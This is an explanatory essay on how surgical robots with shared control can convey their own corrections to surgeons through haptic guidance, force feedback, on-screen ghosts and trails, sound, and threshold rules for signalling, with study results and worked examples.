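Some guidance is meant to prevent problems later in a task. Selvaggio built a system that pushes the surgeon's hand toward a better way of grasping a needle, so that the robot's joints don't reach their limits later in the stitch. In one of his tests without this help, a wrist joint reached its limit partway through and the needle left its planned curve. But when the push comes, the surgeon sees a needle within easy reach and nothing wrong with the grasp. Van den Berg notes that operators sometimes accept haptic interfaces less readily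 because they don't understand the purpose of the system's actions, and proposes visual cues as a remedy.

Moving the instrument can help the surgeon tell what is causing a push on the hand controls. If the push continues when the tip is clearly touching nothing, it cannot come from tissue. But the surgeon has to interrupt the task to check, and the test does not distinguish guidance from a joint limit.

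### Vibration and skin stretch

Another approach is to reserve pushes on the surgeon's hand for tissue forces and signal corrections another way. A small motor can make the grip vibrate when a boundary is active. A skin-stretch device drags a small pad across the fingertip, so it can show the direction of a correction as well as its size. Neither needs to push the whole hand, and Varga and colleagues cite a review by Pacchierotti and Prattichizzo that found such devices easier to keep stable than those that do.

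The surgical evidence is about contact with tissue, not corrections. In studies reviewed by Varga and colleagues, surgical trainees who had feedback of instrument vibrations reported a lower workload, including in live stomach operations. A system combining several kinds of touch feedback on an older da Vinci robot reduced grip force by about half. Quek and others compared skin stretch with ordinary force feedback in surgical tasks.

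These studies suggest that surgeons can use the extra channels, but not that they could distinguish two meanings during an operation. The designs also conflict. If vibration means "the instrument has touched something" on one robot and "the software has moved your instrument" on another, a surgeon who uses both will have to remember what vibration means on each.

### Testing guidance with the da Vinci Research Kit

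Varga and colleagues made such ideas easier to test by publishing open-source software that connects the da Vinci Research Kit to the Haply Inverse3, a compact device that senses the hand's position and pushes back along three axes. A separate stylus senses the hand's orientation. The software scales hand movements down to a quarter of their size.

In their wire-following test, the guidance force was

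force = stiffness × distance from the wire − damping × speed

with the spring term pointing toward the wire. The linear version had a stiffness of 80 newtons per metre. The progressive version had 40 near the wire and 120 further out, so that small movements would stay easy and large errors would meet more resistance. Twenty volunteers with varied experience of teleoperation guided a 20 mm ring along a bent wire, 21 cm long, in a simulation. They tried each method after five minutes' practice with it.

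| | No guidance | Linear | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring force 5 mm from the wire (N) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring force 10 mm from the wire (N) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Spring force 15 mm from the wire (N) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average wire contacts | 31.9 | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| Average time (s) | 96.3 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Median rating of "full control" (−3 to +3) | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

Only the linear version significantly beat no guidance, and the researchers suggest this is because the progressive force was mentally harder to use. The progressive force was also weaker, because the two versions match only when the ring's centre is 15 mm from the wire, and a 20 mm ring touches the wire at about 10 mm. The researchers did not test the two versions directly against each other, so the results do not establish that linear guidance is better.

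Participants rated their control higher when the device was pushing their hands than when it was not, but the difference was not significant. This fits the finding that people who do well tend to feel in control. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the forces meant.

Users could mistake the damping for the spring, because the damping produces a drag of 0.1 newtons at 50 mm a second, the same force the spring produces at 1.25 mm from the wire. A loss of spring force could mean that the ring is perfectly centred, that it has slipped off the wire, or that the software has shut off all force after receiving no new command for half a second.

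The flat screen probably made the guidance more helpful than it would be on a console with a 3D picture. The simulation also left out the physical arm's dynamics. In a demonstration with a real arm, the team ran the controller 1,000 times a second and saw no shaking, but they did not measure the delay directly. They reported that the arm's positioning was accurate to 1 to 2 mm. The software calculates guidance from the position of the hand, so the guidance force could be zero while the real tip was 1 to 2 mm off the path.

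### When the guidance is wrong

A misplaced guide pulls the hand toward the wrong line. Suppose a registration error shifts the guide by 2 mm at the tip, which corresponds to 6 mm at the hand. With the stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre used earlier, a surgeon who stays on the correct line feels a steady sideways force of 1.2 newtons. A surgeon who doesn't resist feels less force and ends up closer to the wrong line.

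The steady push has an advantage over silent blending because a surgeon who can see the correct line can feel that the robot's intended movement differs from their own. They can't tell from the push alone which movement is wrong. A surgeon who can't see the line has little reason to resist the push.

Van den Berg reports that people also weigh guidance forces against what they see according to how reliable each seems. In a standard version of this rule, each source's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a surgeon's estimate of the line's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm from the guidance and 1 mm by eye. The guidance then gets 80% of the weight, and a 2 mm error in it shifts the surgeon's combined estimate by 1.6 mm. If a clear picture reduces the standard deviation by eye to 0.25 mm, the guidance gets 20% and the same error shifts the estimate by 0.4 mm.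 Wrong guidance therefore does the most harm when blood or smoke obscures the view, which is also when a surgeon would most want help.

In 2015, van Oosterhout and others tested inaccurate guidance in *Haptic shared control in tele-manipulation*. Fourteen people did a simulated assembly task with no guidance, accurate guidance, or guidance shifted by a small or large amount. Accurate guidance helped, but shifted guidance could make performance worse, depending on the size and direction of the error. Performance suffered most when people had to slide a part through a tight space, where it could jam.

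The researchers also varied how accurately the controls reproduced contact forces, expecting that a better sense of touch might help people notice the error and cope with it. They found no evidence that it did. The study was small and did not involve surgery, so it could have missed a real benefit, but it does not support the idea that a surgeon who feels tissue more clearly will also recognise bad guidance.

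### What da Vinci 5 force feedback conveys

The da Vinci 5's force feedback conveys the forces between the instruments and tissue. Sensors in special instruments measure pushing, pulling and sideways forces about 1,000 times a second, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*, and motors in the hand controls reproduce them. The FDA (2024) describes the instruments as able to "render forces measured at the instrument tip to the hand controls".

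Intuitive lists six such instruments. Surgeons can adjust the sensitivity, so the same pull on tissue can feel different from one setting to another. An on-screen gauge also shows the force at the tip, from 0 to 6.5 newtons (Intuitive, 2025).

None of these documents describes a force that signals a correction to the surgeon. If software moved the tip 1.3 mm sideways through open space, the sensor would measure no tissue force. If the same movement pressed the tip against an artery, the surgeon would feel the contact, but the force would be the same whether the surgeon or the software had caused it. Force feedback could still help the surgeon catch a harmful correction once the instrument touches something.

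The da Vinci 5's force feedback is mainly meant to make surgery gentler. Intuitive reports up to 43% less force on tissue, based on a preclinical comparison of the high setting with no force feedback while surgeons pulled tissue aside. Varga and colleagues consider the clinical evidence limited because it does not yet separate the effect of force feedback from that of the system's other changes.

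The FDA cleared the da Vinci 5 and its first force feedback instruments in March 2024. Intuitive said at the time that the instruments were optional and that the clearance excluded paediatric and cardiac procedures. In January 2026, the FDA cleared the robot for some heart operations, but only with instruments that lack force feedback, according to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026). The FDA cleared a further application for the force feedback instruments in March 2026. European approval followed in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El robot da Vinci 5 recibe la homologación europea para sus instrumentos* (2026).

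The one specific contraindication in the US labelling is using the force feedback needle driver, which holds the needle during stitching, in hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) or myomectomy (removal of fibroids). The stated reason is a risk of vaginal bleeding that could require readmission or further procedures. The FDA recommends needle drivers without force feedback for stitching in these operations.

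The warning came from a study of 53 patients described in the FDA's clearance summary, which is reproduced in Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set*. Two of the 21 gynaecology patients returned to hospital and one needed another operation. Readmissions for vaginal bleeding were more common than in the same surgeons' earlier robotic cases. The numbers are too small to show that force feedback was responsible, and the summary gives no mechanism. Surgeons who could feel the pull on the thread may have tied their stitches less tightly. If so, an accurate sensation would have changed their technique in a way nobody intended, which is a reason to test any new force cue on the whole task and not just on whether surgeons notice it.

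The da Vinci 5's hand controls may eventually convey more than contact with tissue. Iman Jeddi, who leads da Vinci development, said in a May 2026 announcement that she expects force feedback to play a central role in "augmented dexterity and automated instrument control" (Intuitive, 2026). Intuitive did not explain in the announcement how surgeons would tell a force from the tissue apart from one produced by the automation.

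## Showing and sounding what the robot is doing

A picture can convey much more than a push on the hand controls. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, point out that people take longer to process a picture than a push, but can see from it what the robot will do next.

### What a display can disclose

In the main blending example, the robot's share is 0.4 and the tip ends 1.3 mm from where the surgeon aimed. A display could show five things about this movement.

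| Disclosed | What the surgeon might see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | "Shared control, robot's share 0.4" | Where the robot is pulling |
| Inferred goal | A circle around one blood vessel | The route, and the strength of the pull |
| Planned path | A line from the tip to that vessel | How far the robot has changed this movement |
| Confidence | "61%" beside the vessel | Whether the software has picked the right vessel |
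| The correction | A "ghost" tip 1.3 mm from the real one | Why the robot changed the movement |

A surgeon who knew α and the robot's exact command could in principle work out the correction, but not in the middle of a stitch.

Most displays that researchers have tested show the robot's state or intentions. The headset Chen and colleagues built for their attention-controlled drill shows the planned screw path as a transparent blue cylinder and the drill's current position as a white model. A surgeon can see that the drill has left the path, but not whether their own hand or the robot moved it.

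Showing only the robot's state can still help a great deal. In *Evaluation of Augmented Reality-based Intuitive Interface for Robot-Assisted Transesophageal Echocardiography* (2026), people steered a robotic version of the ultrasound probe used to image the heart from inside the gullet. Their median position error was 13 mm with a flat view and 3 mm with a 3D view.

### Showing the goal and the path

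Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, compared two ways of displaying a robot's intentions with no display. Twenty-seven people wearing augmented-reality headsets used a game controller to make a robot pick up four objects from a table. One group saw no graphics about the robot's intentions. Another saw a sphere around an object once the software gave it a probability above 50% of being the goal. A third saw the sphere and also virtual copies of the gripper at points along its planned path. Everyone worked with blending weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

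| | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement without user input | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Rated predictability (1–5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Rated usability (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

Showing both the goal and the path significantly increased the share of the movement made without user input (p = 0.010) and the predictability rating (p = 0.031). Showing the goal alone changed neither, and the differences in usability were not significant. One likely reason is that the headset had already told participants which object to pick up, but the route was harder to guess. Brooks and Szafir mention that an arm may have to move away from an object briefly to get around a limit in one of its joints, which can look like a mistake.

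The first row of the table, which Brooks and Szafir call "acceptance of assistance", measures how long people left the controls alone. The number of commands people gave per grasp, counted separately, fell from 89 under manual control to 44 at the highest blending weight.

Acceptance is a reasonable measure if the aim is to get people to use the help. It is a poor one if the aim is to have them monitor it, because someone who leaves the controls alone may be checking the path carefully or thinking about something else. The robot in this experiment followed grasps that an expert had demonstrated, so letting it carry on was usually the right choice. To test monitoring, researchers would need to show people some wrong plans as well and compare the two:

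selectivity = acceptance of correct plans − acceptance of wrong plans

In an invented example, one display leads people to accept 58% of movements when the plan is correct and 55% when it is wrong, while another leads them to accept 45% and 10%. People accept more movements with the first display, but the second is much safer because they accept far fewer wrong ones. Automation bias could produce the first pattern, since a neatly drawn path may look trustworthy even when it leads to the wrong place.

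The measure also fits surgery badly because it counts holding still as accepting help. If the surgeon in the blending example holds still while the robot commands (4, 3) mm, the tip moves 0.4 × (4, 3) = (1.6, 1.2) mm, or 2 mm in all. An instrument needs closer watching than usual when it moves and the surgeon's hand does not.

### Four displays on the same controller

When researchers change the display and the robot's behaviour together, nobody can tell which of them made the difference. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, avoided this by testing four displays with one unchanged controller. It guessed which object the user wanted from the joystick and a camera on the arm, and it took a larger share of control as its confidence grew. Twenty-five people used it to put groceries on shelves and to sort rubbish for recycling from a more cluttered table. The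 displays were:

- Sparse visual: a tablet showed a box around the object the robot had inferred as the target.
- Rich visual: the tablet showed boxes around all the candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green.
- Sparse spoken: a voice named the object whenever the inferred target changed.
- Rich spoken: the voice named every candidate with a confidence above 40% and gave the figure.

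All four displays significantly increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the user's goal. The displays did not differ significantly from one another, so showing full confidence values had no measurable advantage over naming the goal.

Belsare and colleagues also report that every display reduced "corrective inputs", which they defined as the number of times the robot's inferred goal switched during a trial, not as movements of the joystick. Someone who pushes hard against a wrong pull for ten seconds without changing the robot's inference makes no corrective input by this definition. The result is therefore better evidence of the inference settling sooner than of people having to push against the robot less.

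The controller was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick. They could see when the robot had picked the wrong object and probably steered more clearly toward the right one. That is useful when putting away groceries, but a surgeon who exaggerates a movement to the left so that the software will pick the left-hand vessel also sends the instrument further left.

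Trust followed a different pattern from agreement, rising significantly only with the sparse visual display in the cluttered sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 (corrected p = 0.033). Participants' favourite interfaces also changed with the task.

| Favourite interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick control without assistance | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
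| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

The sample was small (of 25 participants, 52% is 13 people and 16% is four), but the shift is large enough to suggest that people like confidence figures when there are few objects in view, and ignore them or find them tiring when there are many. One participant said they had not looked at the labels or numbers at all during sorting. An operation looks more like the sorting task, with blood, fat, thread and two or three instruments in view.

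None of these measures shows whether people could notice when the robot made an important error. Higher trust is desirable only if the robot is reliable, and the experiment did not test whether trust fell when the robot was wrong.

### Getting the operator's attention

A display only helps people who are looking at it, so Mullen, Mosier and colleagues combined a headset with a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance (*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, 2021). The vibration could also suggest which way to move. For example, it alternated between the top and bottom of the wrist to suggest moving up or down.

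The wristband acted only when a wrong guess would be costly. The software compared the robot's next step with the best step for each possible goal:

cost of uncertainty = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × loss from not heading straight for it)

The loss is the difference in squared distance to the goal after the step. Suppose two marks are equally likely to be the goal, one 10 mm to either side of the tip's line, and the robot moves 5 mm straight ahead between them. When the marks are 40 mm ahead, the loss is about 12 square millimetres, because a step between them is nearly right for both. When they are 5 mm ahead, the loss is about 62 square millimetres. With a threshold of 40, the wristband would prompt the operator only near the end of the movement.

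Ten people used the system to guide a robot arm at an α of 0.4 while playing a game on a screen at right angles to it. They did better at the game when they wore the wristband (p < 0.01). The headset and wristband together also reduced the time they spent on the joystick and made their guidance more efficient than any other arrangement (p < 0.01). The headset alone did not significantly reduce joystick time compared with an ordinary screen.

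A surgeon at a console rarely looks away for long, so an attention signal would probably help less there. It might help when the surgeon is watching one instrument and the software moves the other. But the wristband was used to request information, not to report a correction, so a surgeon would have to learn that a buzz means the software has moved an instrument and needs no response.

Mbanisi and Gennert used a threshold to keep the screen clear. Fifteen students steered a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels, through a hall full of moving people. The software calculated a safe velocity. It drew the resulting path only when the student's command differed from the safe one by more than a set amount. In some conditions, the joystick also pushed the student's hand toward the safe command.

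The students rated their understanding of the robot's intentions at 5.8 out of 7 with the path and 3.7 with the push alone, although the difference just missed significance (p = 0.072). Thirteen of the fifteen ranked the push alone as the hardest to understand, and nine said seeing something helped them understand the forces. No form of help significantly changed how well they drove. The experiment did not include a path that was always visible, so it does not show whether the threshold itself was an improvement.

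### Showing the correction itself

A display of the correction has to show what the operator asked for alongside what the robot did. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) describes a wheelchair that replaced a joystick command with a safer one when it predicted a collision. In the driver's headset, a green arrow pointed where the joystick pointed and a red arrow showed the command that went to the motors, so the driver could see a correction when the arrows separated.

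Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course four times. Half of the drivers were shown graphics that included the arrows, a predicted path, obstacle markers and a rear-view picture. This group was slower in every round, including the last, when the researchers had switched the graphics off, so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start. The headset's narrow field of view also hid some of the graphics.

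The drivers' comments matter more for surgery than their times. Many did not know whether they were supposed to steer toward the red arrow or just note it. They rated the arrows 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 for the rear-view picture. A ghost instrument could cause the same confusion. A surgeon who mistook the ghost for a target would undo the correction by moving the real tip toward it.

*Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020), a later study with the wheelchair, found that people with visual feedback recovered faster when the chair did not do what they expected. Recovery time is a better measure for surgeons than driving speed because it covers the moments when the robot's actions differ from what the person expects.

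van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026), in *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation*, tested something very close to a ghost instrument. Their operators used handheld controllers to make two robot arms lift or slide a box. Each arm behaved as if a rubber band joined it to the position the operator had commanded. When the box was in the way, the arm stopped at its surface while the commanded position moved on inside it, and the band pulled harder as the gap grew. A gap of 10 mm meant a force of 2 newtons. A headset drew a blue copy of the arm's end at the commanded position and a line from it to the real one. Without this display, an arm that barely touched the box looked the same as one that gripped it firmly.

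Seventeen people lifted a box 24% faster when a display showed them the gap between commanded and actual position (p = 0.01). The display made no difference when they slid the box along the table, where force mattered less. The result shows that people can use such a gap after a few practice trials, but the box caused the gap, so the experiment does not show whether they would understand a correction made by an assisting program. A surgical boundary that stops the instrument tip at 4 mm when the surgeon has commanded 5 mm would produce the same kind of picture.

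Some surgical displays already show how a robot has corrected a movement, or could be used to do so. A blue circle helped operators of the handheld tool Micron by marking where the tip would be with the motors off, so it showed the correction continuously. In *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery*, Richter, Zhang and colleagues (2018) drew a predicted instrument in the 3D view of a da Vinci and tested it with ten people. The prediction moves at once, and the delayed image of the real instrument catches up. They designed the display to overcome delay, but it could also reveal a correction. If software beside the patient changed the command and the prediction left out that change, the real instrument would not reach the predicted position.

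A ghost could also show that an arm has stalled. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an operation on a live pig in which the robot beside the animal stalled for 3.7 minutes. The console kept sending target positions, but the measured positions of both instrument tips did not change. A ghost drawn at the target positions would have moved away from the motionless instruments as soon as the surgeon moved a hand.

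### Deciding where the ghost goes

The ghost should appear where the surgeon expects the tip to be. Software can only estimate that point from the hand movement and the current settings, and the estimate goes wrong in several ways.

The ghost cannot show that the settings have changed. If a surgeon were working under the wrong profile, the ghost and the tip would stay together while both moved too far or not far enough. The screen therefore also has to show the scaling ratio.

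The ghost also has to stay still while the surgeon uses the clutch to disconnect the controls. In the pig operation, the surgeon's right hand moved a median of 56.5 mm per disconnection. At 3:1 scaling, a ghost that followed the hand would have ended up 19 mm from the tip even if the robot had corrected nothing.

The arm's own lag also separates the ghost from the real tip. The general-purpose arms in the rabbit operations trailed a steady movement by about 0.29 seconds. At a tip speed of 17 mm a second, this puts the ghost nearly 5 mm ahead. The software could compare the ghost with the target it sends to the arm instead of with the real tip. That would remove the lag from the comparison, but it would also hide faults such as the friction that made some da Vinci instruments stall.

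The hardest choice is how many past corrections the ghost should include. A surgeon who wants to move 5 mm straight to the right against the robot's upward pull has to command (5.7, −2) mm. After one such movement, the ghost is 2.1 mm from the tip. If the software adds the corrections together, the gap grows to 8.4 mm after four movements, even though the tip is exactly where the surgeon wants it. If the software resets the ghost before each movement, the gap never exceeds 2.1 mm, but the surgeon cannot see that the robot has been pulling the same way for some time.

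Even a well-placed ghost shows only what happened. Alonso and de la Puente list questions that a US Defense Department research programme wanted explanations to answer, including why the system did one thing and not another, and how the user can correct an error. A short label beside the ghost, such as "boundary", "guide" or "joint limit", would partly answer the first question.

### Room in the surgeon's view

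Augmented reality is already adding graphics to the console display, where space is limited. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) describes a preclinical system that can add 3D models of the anatomy, directions from tool to target and live ultrasound to the surgeon's view on several versions of the da Vinci robot. Its developers tested seven technical properties, including the accuracy of the overlays, their timing and their repeatability. These tests would not detect whether a surgeon could miss the most important graphic among several accurate ones.

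Anything drawn over the operation also hides tissue. One remedy is to detect the instruments and keep the graphics off them, as De Backer and others did for kidney surgery. According to *TransGHOST* (2026), which covers eye surgery, this keeps the instrument visible but does not reveal the tissue behind it. TransGHOST fills in that tissue from earlier frames of the video, and its developers want it to keep a record of where each restored pixel came from. Despite its name, TransGHOST is unrelated to ghost instruments. Using both would complicate the display, because the surgeon would see tissue from earlier frames behind a real instrument, next to a ghost instrument that is not physically there.

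A thin line from the instrument's tip to where the surgeon's command would have taken it shows a 1.3 mm difference more clearly than a ghost image of the whole instrument, and it covers less tissue. Most surgical instruments are several millimetres wide, so the ghost would overlap the real one almost entirely.

TransGHOST has a target delay of less than 100 milliseconds, which earlier work reported as acceptable for surgical video. At 17 mm a second, the tip moves 1.7 mm in 100 milliseconds. If the graphics arrived that long after the picture of the instrument, the line could show a larger correction than the real one in the blending example, or a correction when there was none. Delaying the picture by the same amount would fix the mismatch but make the whole robot feel slower.

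If a correction lasts only a tenth of a second, a surgeon who is looking at the needle is likely to miss a line that appears for that long. The software could instead leave two fading trails on the screen for a second or two, one for the commanded path and one for the path the tip took, so that the surgeon could look at them between movements. The trails would explain the correction, but too late for the surgeon to stop it.

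### Sound

Sound can inform the surgeon without changing the picture. *Interactive Shape Sonification for Tumor Localization in Breast Cancer Surgery* (2023) recommends it for moments when the surgeon has to watch the surgical site and graphics might distract. It describes an earlier system that turned the direction from a tool to its target into pitch and the distance into the speed of a beat. The simulator in *Fully Immersive Virtual Reality for Skull-base Surgery* (2023) lowers the pitch of a virtual drill's sound as the cutting force rises, and shows a written warning when the drill touches forbidden anatomy.

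A robot could signal corrections in the same way, staying silent when the instrument tip follows the surgeon's hand and playing a beat that quickens as the gap grows. The beat would show the size of the correction. Direction is harder to convey, because pitch can suggest up and down but has no natural link to left, right or depth.

Speech is too slow to describe single movements. Belsare's rich spoken display used sentences such as "I am 60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle", followed by the figure for the cup. The whole announcement takes about eight seconds at a normal speaking speed, while a surgeon's hand moving at 50 mm a second covers 15 mm in 0.3 seconds. One participant found the rich spoken version "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Some people liked the sparse version because it saved them from looking back and forth between the objects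 and the tablet. A surgeon with a single view gains less from this, but might find one spoken word useful when the goal or the mode changes.

The participants in that study wore headphones, but surgeons work with a team. If the sound came from a loudspeaker, the assistant at the bedside would also know that the software was moving an instrument, which could matter when their hands are close to the robot's arms. But the assistant doesn't know what the surgeon intended, so they can't judge whether the correction was right. The sound would also compete with conversation and the anaesthetic monitors. The da Vinci Si already beeps when an outside force stops an arm, so using a similar sound for corrections could make people look for a collision. One compromise is to let only the surgeon hear ordinary corrections and to use the loudspeaker for changes of mode.

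### A threshold rule and what it misses

The robot should not signal every correction, whether with a line or a sound. Suppose a surgeon makes 20 movements a minute and the software slightly alters a quarter of them. That would produce 300 signals an hour. If only six of them matter, the surgeon learns that 98% are safe to ignore and may begin to ignore the rest, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

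The usual answer is a threshold. The da Vinci Research Kit already has a drastic one. According to *Sensory Glove-Based Surgical Robot User Interface* (2024), it shuts down when the instrument's position differs too much from the one the console calls for, for example because a peg is holding the instrument. A gentler rule might be:

signal if the correction exceeds 1 mm for at least 0.2 seconds

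Here the software measures the correction from the start of each hand movement, using the current settings. The size limit is meant to exclude trivial changes, and the time limit to exclude flickers and sensor noise. The table shows how the rule applies to situations from earlier examples and to two new ones.

| Event | Correction the software measures | Signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pulls the tip off the surgeon's line | 1.3 mm, lasting | Yes, but late |
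| A guide moves the tip toward its path | 2 mm, lasting | Yes |
| A boundary stops the tip at 4 mm instead of 5 mm | 1 mm, lasting | No |
| The robot pulls the tip toward a vessel and back | 3 mm for 0.1 seconds | No |
| The robot pulls the same way in ten movements | 0.5 mm each time | No |
| The boundary is 2 mm too far away | None | No |
| The surgeon works at the wrong scaling ratio | None | No |

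The signal in the first row is late because the correction takes time to build up. In a movement lasting 0.3 seconds, the gap passes 1 mm after 0.24 seconds and the signal comes at 0.44 seconds, after the hand has stopped. The surgeon can still move the tip back, which is enough in open space but not if the tip was cutting.

The boundary in the third row falls exactly on the limit. Missing it does no harm if the boundary is in the right place, though the surgeon may wonder why the tip has stopped. The brief pull in the fourth row is more dangerous, because an instrument can damage a vessel in a tenth of a second. The ten small pulls could add up to 5 mm if the surgeon did not steer against them, even though each one would count as trivial under the rule.

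No choice of threshold would catch the events in the last two rows, because the software measures no correction in either.

Lowering the limits would catch more of the other events and bring back the flood of signals. A fixed limit is also wrong for many places in the body. A correction of 1 mm hardly matters in an open part of the abdomen, while in eye surgery a tool like Micron makes corrections of a fifth of a millimetre that this rule would never report. The limit could instead depend on what is nearby:

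signal if the correction exceeds a quarter of the distance to the nearest structure at risk

The robot would signal corrections larger than 2 mm when an artery is 8 mm away, and larger than 0.5 mm when the artery is 2 mm away. This rule is more sensible, but it needs a map of the arteries. If the registration is wrong or the tissue has moved, the robot will signal most often in the wrong place.

Developers could compare such rules without disturbing any surgeon by running them on recorded operations and counting the signals each would have given. Surgeons could then watch video of the moments each rule flagged and a sample of those it did not, and mark the ones they would have wanted to know about.
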